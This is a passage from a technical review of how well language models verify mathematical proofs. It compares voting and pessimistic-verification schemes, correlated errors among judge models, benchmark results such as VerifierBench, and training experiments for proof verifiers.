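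The table below gives results on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Only solutions with full marks counted as valid. Costs are in output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Text that the model reads has a lower price, so it is converted to the number of output tokens that would cost the same.

| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78% | 2,976 |
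| GPT-5-mini, twelve checks of the whole proof | 87% | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 85% | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B, one check | 52% | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B, twelve checks of the whole proof | 77% | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B, progressive | 79% | 11,680 |

The progressive version did about as well as twelve full checks while using between a fifth and a third of the compute. It saves compute partly by stopping early. Another likely reason for the saving is that its checks differ more from one another, since a model checking only six lines may detect an error it misses when checking the whole proof.

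These gains are larger than the 3 points that Kong and colleagues got from eight passes. Their verifier had already been trained for this task with reinforcement learning, which may have made its verdicts more consistent and left fewer errors for repeated passes to correct. The proofs and models also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison why the gains were larger.

GPT-5-mini's TPR fell from 92.3% to 85.7% with the progressive version. To check whether this drop was real, Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the graders had marked valid and the models had rejected. They judged that GPT-5-mini had found a critical error in 10 of 20 such proofs, a minor one in 6, and no real error in 4. GPT-5 had found critical errors in 9 of 20. Qwen3-30B had found only 1, and 18 of its 20 objections were baseless. The strict rule therefore probably makes a strong model reject fewer good proofs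 than the labels indicate, while a weak model does reject many. The review covered only these disputed rejections, and the reviewers had developed the method themselves, so an independent review would be useful.

The team also had Gemini 3 Pro write and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO, using its own checks as feedback. It scored 13 of 42 points without checks, 17 with twelve full checks and 22 with the progressive version. Most of the improvement came from one problem, on which its score rose from 0 to 7. Its score on another problem fell from 6 to 4.

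### Majority voting

Huang and colleagues found that combining verdicts by majority vote barely changed GPT-5-mini's results on proofs. This is because majority voting strengthens whichever verdict the model already favours. If each pass has a 30% chance of finding the error in an invalid proof, a majority of seven independent passes will reject the proof only 13% of the time, which is worse than a single pass. Pessimistic verification with the same seven passes will reject it 92% of the time.

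If a valid proof has a 10% chance of a false alarm on each pass, a majority vote will almost always accept it, but pessimistic verification will accept it only 48% of the time. DeepSeek's procedure tries to combine the advantages of both rules. It can catch errors that most passes miss, because a few reports are enough to reject a proof, and it removes false alarms by taking a majority vote among meta-verifications.

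In some of its tests, DeepSeek scored its generator's proofs by majority vote of 8 or 32 verifier reports. Those scores could be too high, because a flawed proof passes if most reports miss the error. For its hardest contest problems, DeepSeek required all 64 reports to pass a proof.

Majority voting does somewhat better when the judge checks one plain requirement at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six models vote repeatedly on whether research reports and coding sessions met written criteria. Voting raised a model's balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) by at most 1.2 points on research reports and 4.5 points on coding sessions. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

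One model, gpt-oss-120b, gained 0.6 points on coding sessions with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. For about a fifth of the criteria, it gave the wrong answer in most of its nine runs. A single vote was right on 10.5% of these criteria and a majority of seven on only 2.4%, because the majority outvoted the occasional correct answer. By then the model was already right almost every time on the remaining criteria, so voting had little to gain there.

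### Using different models

Different models can make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of them can improve on a single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

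To measure the overlap, Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall from that prediction.

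Newer, more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, since the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

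Several models can disagree with the human label in the same way without having misunderstood the item. The 2026 paper *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 confident errors by a judge called Decider Choice. Three language-model judges repeated these errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 predicted by the paper's baseline. But the human raters had been unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items. On the other 67, the models may all have followed the wording of the criterion while some of the raters read it differently.

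Peng and colleagues found less overlap on their tasks. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared errors made up an average of 16% of all errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. Both figures are still higher than would be expected if the models erred independently. Two independent judges that were each wrong 8% of the time would share about 4% of their combined errors.

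Hossain and colleagues found that the most independent pairs of judges combined a frontier model with a small open one, with an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies did better, at 93.3%, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Under pessimistic verification, such weak judges could do more harm, because each false alarm would reject a valid proof unless a meta-verifier caught it.

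## Tests against expert labels

The most direct way to test a verifier is to give it proofs that experts have already judged and compare its verdicts with theirs. The most detailed such test is VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026 as part of *AdvancedMathBench*. It contains 888 proofs written by language models, each with an expert's verdict and an account of its errors.

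### How VerifierBench works

The problems come from university courses, doctoral qualifying examinations, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because a model's proof often contains a harmless error before a fatal one. They recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. For example, one proof is meant to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. The expert marked a muddled sign convention as recoverable. The fatal error, four steps later, is that the proof shows a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists.

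The scoring counts a proof as valid only if the expert found no errors, recoverable or not, so a single slip of notation makes it invalid. A verifier that rightly judges the slip harmless and passes the proof is scored as wrong. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the invalid proofs have only recoverable errors, or how often two of their experts agreed.

The proofs are also unusually hard to judge. The team chose them by having Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, check each candidate several times. They discarded proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied. Verifiers should therefore score lower on this set than on ordinary proofs. But this filter probably also removed flawed proofs that the model accepted every time, since at that stage they look like easy valid ones. As a result, VerifierBench may underestimate how often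 a verifier misses the same error on every check.

The experts could see models' assessments of each proof while they labelled it, though they were told not to trust these assessments. Seeing them could still have biased the labels towards the models' assessments. Dekoninck and colleagues tested for this bias in the Open Proof Corpus, where judges saw a list of possible problems in the proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often before they had these lists as afterwards.

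### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Each model in the test had to list the errors it found. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then served as the meta-verifier and compared the list with the expert's annotation. For an invalid proof, it gave one of four scores:

- **1** if the model found every relevant error and reported no significant false ones.
- **0.75** if it found the fatal error but missed a recoverable one or added a minor false one.
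- **0.5** if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error, or if false errors made up much of its report.
- **0** if it accepted the proof.

The meta-verifier, which is given the expert's annotation, agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The same model is one of the weakest verifiers in the test, so having the annotation makes the job much easier.

The table below gives results for eight of the eleven entries, averaged over four runs. It lists each measure first for the verdicts alone, then for the verdicts and reasons together.

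| Model | TPR | TPR, with reasons | TNR | TNR, with reasons | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
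| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 95.3 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The last two models have identical verdict scores, and gpt-oss-120b's TPR rises slightly when reasons are also scored, which should be impossible. One of those rows may contain a copying error.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest balanced F1 when reasons are counted, at 65.1, and GPT-5.5-xhigh is almost level. Across all eleven entries, counting reasons lowers the TNR by 12.3 points on average and balanced F1 by 9.0. The TPR hardly changes, because a model that correctly passes a valid proof has no errors to explain.

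The TNR with reasons is an average of partial credit, not the share of invalid proofs that a model rejected for the right reason. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs and scored 55.1, which is about 0.75 per correct rejection. It would get this average if it found the fatal error every time but always left something out, or if half of its correct rejections were perfect and the other half missed the fatal error. So anywhere from almost none to about half of its correct rejections could rest mainly on the wrong error.

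Models can also lose credit for overlooking a minor slip or reporting a real error that the expert missed, so false reasons don't explain the whole drop. Even so, the drop suggests that general-purpose models, like DeepSeek's verifier, reach correct verdicts with poor reasons, which supports DeepSeek's decision to check its verifier's reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the bad proofs and had the lowest true negative rate (TNR) for verdicts. When it did reject a bad proof, its report usually matched the expert's closely, and it scored about 0.92 per correct rejection, the highest of any model. Leniency alone doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was also lenient and scored about 0.80.

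### Strict and lenient verifiers

Kong and colleagues classified the mistaken verdicts of two models. About half of the 888 proofs are valid, so the error counts for valid and invalid proofs can be compared directly.

| | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid proofs rejected** | **95** | **17** |
| Too strict | 94 | 12 |
| Other reasons | 1 | 5 |
| **Invalid proofs accepted** | **112** | **251** |
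| Missed an unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Missed a calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Missed a gap, such as an omitted case | 14 | 45 |
| Missed a misreading of the problem | 11 | 33 |
| Missed a wrong cross-reference | 11 | 14 |
| Missed another error | 10 | 27 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh often treated ordinary omissions as errors. For example, it rejected a valid stability argument for using a standard approximation without deriving it. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected few valid proofs but accepted more than twice as many invalid ones as GPT-5.5-xhigh.

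Some of these mistakes concern what counts as an error. The experts allowed conventional omissions but counted a wrong cross-reference as an error even when the statement itself was correct. A model could hardly have inferred this standard from its instructions, which told it to judge poorly justified steps "conservatively". The meta-verifier also determined a model's verdict mainly by whether the model's list of errors was empty, so a model that listed a minor objection could be counted as rejecting the proof. A more exact rubric, or training on the experts' labels, might correct many of these mistakes.

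It would probably do less for the more serious ones. Leaps, calculation errors and gaps account for about 70% of the invalid proofs that each model accepted. These errors may be the hardest to notice, or just the most common. We can't tell which, because Kong and colleagues don't report how common each type of error is across all the invalid proofs.

How far a user can trust an accepted proof also depends on how many of the proofs were valid to begin with. If p is the share of valid proofs, then

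share of accepted proofs that are valid = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

If a verifier accepts valid and invalid proofs at the same rates as GPT-5.5-xhigh, 75% of the proofs it accepts are valid when half of all proofs are valid, but only 25% are when a tenth of all proofs are valid. With Intern-S2-Preview-35B's rates, the figures are 61% and 15%. This drop matters most for hard problems, where models write few valid proofs.

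*LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level lemmas, had models write proofs of 240 lemmas. A language-model judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of each model's proofs. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and upheld 67–83% of each model's, much better than the 25% in the calculation above. If most of the proofs the judge rejected were invalid, it must have caught about 95% of the invalid ones. Ordinary bad proofs are evidently easier to catch than those in VerifierBench. Up to a third of the accepted proofs were still wrong, because so many proofs were invalid that even a small error rate let several through. These percentages are rough, since the reviewers saw only 10 to 20 proofs per model.

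### Whether good provers make good judges

Kong and colleagues tested whether models that are better at proving theorems are also better at judging proofs of them. Using 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both parts of *AdvancedMathBench*, they compared how well each model proved the problems with how well it judged 91 existing proofs of them. The table below gives the Spearman correlations between proving and judging scores, which measure how similarly the two scores rank the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

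| Judging score, with reasons | Correlation with proving score |
|---|---|
| TPR | −0.492 |
| TNR | 0.784 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Better provers caught more invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones, so they were hardly better judges overall. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, with a score of 62%, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs and came eighth of eleven in balanced F1. GLM-5.2 was the best judge but came seventh as a prover. gpt-oss-120b proved about 6% of the theorems, and it accepted 96% of the valid proofs and most of the invalid ones.

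A likely explanation is that finding a hidden gap requires following the argument closely, which takes much the same skill as writing the proof. Deciding whether a gap matters takes a sense of what mathematicians normally leave out, which a strong prover may lack. If this is right, making a model better at proving theorems would raise its TNR, but the model would still need examples of proofs that experts accept to learn which gaps matter.

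The evidence for this is thin. There are only eleven entries, and two of them are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The correlation with balanced F1 depends heavily on the two weakest provers, which were also the weakest judges. Without them, it falls from 0.21 to about −0.44, and the correlation with TNR falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. Of the three correlations, only the one with TNR is strong enough to take seriously. The team's trained verifier, not experts, graded the models' proofs, so the proving scores include that verifier's mistakes.

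### Why average grades look better than single verdicts

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, for which human experts graded 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems from 0 to 7. A model sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, chose the right category for 54.0% of solutions. Guessing would get about 25%, because the four categories are about the same size. Scores from 2025 tests are now mainly of historical interest.

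The same paper describes ProofAutoGrader, a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose grades had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with experts' grades. One reason for the better result is that ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and grading guidelines. The other is that Luong and colleagues compared each model's average grade over 30 problems, which cancels out many of the grader's mistakes. If a grader is typically off by 2 points on a single proof, and its errors are independent and as often too high as too low, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Averaging makes the grader useful for ranking models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular proof is right. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human graders.

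Averages can also hide a consistent type of mistake. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that ProofAutoGrader tends to give extreme grades to solutions that deserve middle ones. It graded 98 almost correct solutions as correct and another 27 as incorrect. An automated search produced a replacement that gave more middle grades and was about 4 points more accurate overall, although it graded slightly fewer of the fully correct solutions as correct.

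### What a reference solution adds

A verifier that is given a correct solution doesn't have to work out how to solve the problem. Two 2026 studies of IMO-GradingBench suggest that having one matters most for weaker models.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as verifiers on IMO-GradingBench and two other collections of olympiad proofs, without giving them reference solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models wrongly rejected valid proofs only about 1 percentage point more often than the frontier models, but they accepted flawed ones about 13 percentage points more often. The team describes two ways in which gpt-oss-120b accepted a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeated the proof's invalid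 inference as though it had derived the step itself. At other times it supplied a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave the models a reference solution, and the gap between cheap and expensive models disappeared. On 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1% over four runs, so its small lead means little, but it cost about a hundredth as much as Claude.

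Grayzel's figures imply a true negative rate of about 82% for gpt-oss-120b on all 1,000 proofs, more than twice its 38.7% on VerifierBench. The reference solution probably explains part of the difference. But VerifierBench has more advanced mathematics, proofs that are harder to judge, and a stricter definition of validity, since Grayzel counted a score of 6 out of 7 as a pass. The two 2026 studies also differ in their measures and pass marks, so they don't isolate the effect of the reference.

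The strictest rule Grayzel tried accepted a proof only if three cheap models passed it. It still accepted 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, about one in seven of all it accepted. Many of these were close calls, as the humans had given 32 of them a 4 or 5. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and it agreed with the humans on 22 and with the cheap models on 18. Its decisions often depended on a technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

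Small differences between models in these tests don't reliably hold on other sets of proofs. Of Grayzel's three cheap models, Gemma-4-31B agreed least with the human graders on IMO-GradingBench and most on a separate set of 435 proofs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the opposite.

Models still struggle to assign partial credit, even with a reference solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises a grade by the square of its distance from the right one. Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53.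 Several models were much too generous. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave on average 1.35 points too many out of 7, even with the reference.

The same study gives some support to the idea behind meta-verification, that checking a stated judgment is easier than making one. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the justifications were. With a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts, Gemini 3 Pro had a kappa of 0.45. Using the fairness ratings to choose the grade raised it to 0.63. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by only 0.02. The method also needs a reference solution, and the test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems.

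### How much the prompt matters

A general-purpose model has no fixed standard for what counts as a valid proof, so its score depends on its prompt. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts with each model, and the one that demanded a strict check of every step made the models reject many more valid proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

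They then used an automated search to find better prompts for gpt-oss-120b. It produced twelve that emphasise different kinds of checking, such as looking for counterexamples to each lemma, or trying to repair the proof and rejecting it if it needs repair. On 140 flawed proofs, the model found the annotated error in nearly every case with at least one of the twelve prompts, and in 108 cases with the strictest prompt alone. Another model had written most of the annotations, and the team checked only 15 of them. The result still suggests that gpt-oss-120b can find many errors that it misses under ordinary instructions.

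Individual prompts rejected up to 37% of valid proofs, so requiring a proof to pass a check with every one of these prompts would eliminate too many valid proofs. The final version therefore runs twelve checks with eight prompts and accepts a proof that passes at least eight of the checks. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%. The team had tuned the prompts on gpt-oss-120b, but the prompts also improved all four of the smaller models. Part of the models' weakness in these tests therefore comes from the instructions, and training on a rubric might also correct it.

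### Judges trained on expert labels

Few of the models in these tests were trained on expert labels for the rubric being tested. One exception is an 8-billion-parameter judge that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on the Open Proof Corpus. It gave the right verdict on 88.1% of proofs, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5, the best general-purpose model they tested. Both figures are close to the rate at which two human judges agreed with each other.

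The small judge did not hold up well in later use, although these 2025 results looked like human-level judging. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), several of the same researchers needed an affordable way to check proofs by newer models. They tried their own judge along with gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.1 Fast, and rejected all three because each was either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs. They give no figures and don't say which problem each judge had. A judge trained on proofs by one group of models may well do worse on proofs by another group, whose mistakes look different.

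The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained also scored higher than GPT-5.5-xhigh on its 94 held-out proofs. Nearly all the other results here come from prompted general-purpose models. Those results show how hard the task is and what an untrained judge gets wrong, but not how reliable a verifier becomes after training on expert labels.

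## Training experiments on what improves a verifier

Kong and colleagues tested their verifier on the same 94 proofs after each change to its training, so their results roughly show what each change contributed. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had accepted most of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench. The final training set had about 2,000 proofs with expert annotations and about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired. They trained the model with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, which reinforces reports with above-average rewards.

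| Verifier, one pass | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for sound reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Harder annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |

The second and third rows compare two rewards. The last two rows keep the reward for reasons and add training data. The eight-pass rates suggest that 34 of the 94 proofs are valid and 60 invalid. If so, the reward for verdicts made the model catch about nine more invalid proofs and reject about four more valid ones.

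### Rewarding sound reasons

For the third row, gpt-oss-120b scored each report against the expert's annotation, as in VerifierBench, and the score became the reward. Balanced F1 was 2.6 points higher than with the reward for verdicts alone, a difference of about three invalid proofs.

A gain this small could easily be due to chance. With 34 valid and 60 invalid proofs, the standard error of one balanced F1 score is about 5 points. Some of this error cancels in the difference between the two scores, because both verifiers judged the same proofs. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The correlation would have to be about 0.97 for the gain to reach twice its standard error. Repeating the training would also produce somewhat different verifiers, which adds uncertainty.

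A reward for reasons could still plausibly improve verdicts. When every report on a proof gives the right verdict, a reward for verdicts alone is the same for all of them, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that proof. If the proof is invalid, a reward for reasons can still separate the good reports from the bad ones. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses the same idea to train judges that compare two answers. When all of a judge's sampled verdicts are right, the method trains it to prefer the better-reasoned ones.

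In Kong and colleagues' experiment, however, the reasons hardly improved. The average credit per correct rejection, which is the TNR with reasons divided by the TNR for verdicts, was 0.83 for the untrained model, 0.81 with the reward for verdicts and 0.82 with the reward for reasons. In DeepSeek's experiment, by contrast, the verifier's reports got better ratings but its verdicts got no more accurate. The size of the penalty may explain some of the difference. If a report rejects a bad proof only for invented faults, Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier gives it 0.5, but DeepSeek's should give it 0.

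*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the same two kinds of reward for general-purpose judges, keeping the rest of the training unchanged. The judge rewarded for both reasons and verdicts did better, especially on tasks that need complex reasoning, such as judging code. A third judge, rewarded only for its reasons, learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. This supports DeepSeek's choice to multiply the two rewards. *R-Align* (2026) uses a similar combined reward, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, so the judge learns to match another model's reasons instead of an expert's.

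### Harder cases and repaired proofs

Kong and colleagues next added more annotated proofs, choosing ones on which the untrained model's verdicts varied. Most of these hard cases were invalid. Training on them raised the share of invalid proofs the verifier rejected (its TNR) to 79.8%, but it now also rejected 43% of valid proofs.

A verifier that sees mostly invalid proofs in training earns more reward by rejecting whenever it is unsure. Suppose that a kind of terse step is twice as common in valid proofs as in invalid ones. If half of the training proofs are valid, two-thirds of the proofs with such a step are valid, and the verifier does best to accept them. If only a fifth are valid, the share falls to one-third, and the verifier does best to reject them, even though the step is equally strong evidence of validity in both cases.

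To restore the balance, the team needed more valid proofs that were also hard to judge. The experts had suggested a correction for each flawed proof, so the team had the models that wrote the proofs make those corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and similar models then checked the revised proofs, and those that passed became valid examples. With these added to the training data, the verifier accepted about eight more of the 34 valid proofs in the test, but also about two more of the 60 invalid ones. The gain of 12.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

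The repaired proofs seem to have helped the verifier distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, not just made it lenient again. It rejected 77% of invalid proofs, compared with 52% for the untrained model, and still accepted slightly more valid ones. Greater leniency alone would have made it accept many more invalid proofs too. The repaired proofs probably helped because each has the same topic and style as its flawed original but a different label, so the verifier has to find the step that changed.

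The repaired proofs may also have helped for a reason that would not carry over to new problems. The team wrote its training proofs for the benchmark's own problems, and apparently held out only the 94 proofs, not the problems they solve. The verifier may therefore have seen repaired proofs of the same problems it was tested on, and learned what a correct argument for each one looks like. The repaired proofs also enlarged the training set by more than half, and the ablation did not test adding the same number of ordinary valid proofs instead.

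Some of the repaired proofs are probably still wrong. On VerifierBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5-xhigh each accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. Any error the checks missed entered the training data in a proof labeled valid.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5-xhigh

With eight-pass acceptance, the final verifier's balanced F1 on 94 proofs is 82.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. These scores are based only on verdicts. When reasons are graded too, the scores are 73.9% and 61.6%, but the model that graded the reasons also supplied the reward in training.

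Eight passes account for 3 points of the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh. With one pass, the trained verifier accepts 81% of valid proofs and rejects 77% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 63% and rejects 80%. The trained verifier's single-pass advantage therefore comes from rejecting fewer valid proofs, not from catching more errors. Training has taught a much smaller model which omissions these experts allow, which is useful to anyone who wants proofs graded by the same standard.

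It is hard to say how large the lead would be on new problems. Its standard error is about 5 to 7 points, and the trained verifier may benefit from familiarity with the test problems. The trained verifier's instructions also include a reference solution, and it is unclear whether GPT-5.5-xhigh received one. The 94 proofs may not be typical of VerifierBench either. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 79% of valid proofs on the full benchmark but 63% here, and the untrained Intern model's rate fell from 95% to 76%. The 82.1% figure should therefore not be compared with scores on the full benchmark.

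### Better at mathematics, or only stricter

A verifier can improve its score by matching the graders' strictness without getting better at finding errors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish gains from matching strictness from gains in finding errors. They trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, with a reward that depended only on whether the model's verdict matched the human judge's.

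They then tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. A solution with a wrong answer can't be valid, so a judge that follows the mathematics should reject it. The precision and recall that they report imply these acceptance rates:

| Solutions accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 67% | 17% |
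| Wrong final answer | 44% | 10% |

Training made the model reject far more solutions, both those with right answers and those with wrong ones. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% afterwards, a difference within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to notice missing justifications and to apply a stricter standard. This test is somewhat harsh, because a solution with the right answer may still deserve rejection for its reasoning. Even so, a better judge should have become much less likely to accept wrong answers relative to right ones, and the trained model improved very little on this measure.

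A stricter prompt had some of the same effect as training. The team compared a prompt from the Open Proof Corpus, which describes the errors and omissions a judge should tolerate, with one that demands rigorous justification of every step. They tested both on 204 proofs from 2025 contests. With the first prompt, only 23% of the proofs the untrained model accepted were valid. Training raised this to 54%, while the strict prompt raised it to 58% without training.

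The labels may have encouraged superficial learning, because a verifier trained on this corpus could earn much of its reward from surface patterns in the problems and proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that calls a proof correct if the problem doesn't mention a triangle and the text contains three hyphens in a row, and incorrect otherwise. The rule matched 65% of the human verdicts in the corpus's test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical representations of the texts matched 75%.

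### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested their model with a marking scheme for each problem. They call each scheme a rubric, but it describes the solution to one problem, unlike DeepSeek's rubric, which defines validity for all proofs. The table below covers 429 olympiad-level proofs, each graded by a majority vote of five judgments. The rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that about 94 of the proofs were valid.

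| Qwen3-30B | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91% | 60% | 73% |
| Untrained, with marking scheme | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Trained | 66% | 93% | 77% |
| Trained and tested with marking scheme | 76% | 94% | 84% |
| Trained without marking scheme, tested with it | 59% | 97% | 74% |

On these proofs, giving the untrained model a marking scheme helped more than training did, and training added nothing once the model had the scheme. Training with a reference proof instead of a marking scheme gave almost the same result. This fits the evidence from IMO-GradingBench that weaker models gain most from a reference.

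On the 204 contest proofs, however, the marking scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid from 23% to only 24% for the untrained model, and the share fell from 54% to 40% for the trained model. The model that trained without a scheme and received one only in the test did best on these proofs, at 60%, but was among the weaker versions on the larger set of 429. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that a reference proof or marking scheme brings no substantial gain in judging proofs. That fits the contest proofs, but on the larger set the untrained model gained 12 points. The schemes for that set came with reference proofs, which may have made them more useful.

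Reference solutions also do little to prevent some verification errors. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 had critical errors. Neither giving it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

### Many labels from models, or few from people

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used other models to label most of its 20,904 training examples because expert labels are expensive. DeepSeek-R1 judged each generated proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the team discarded combinations where the labels were too often wrong. In the remaining combinations, the labels agreed with human judgment 94.3% of the time on average.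 The checking took under 100 hours, and the team estimates that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

They trained models of three sizes with a reward for the verdict. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Parameters | Team's own test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
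| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

The gains are consistent, but the ProofBench scores are low. Mahdavi and colleagues' 429 proofs come from the same collection, and only about 22% of them were valid, even with a more generous pass mark. A judge that rejected every proof would therefore score at least 78%.

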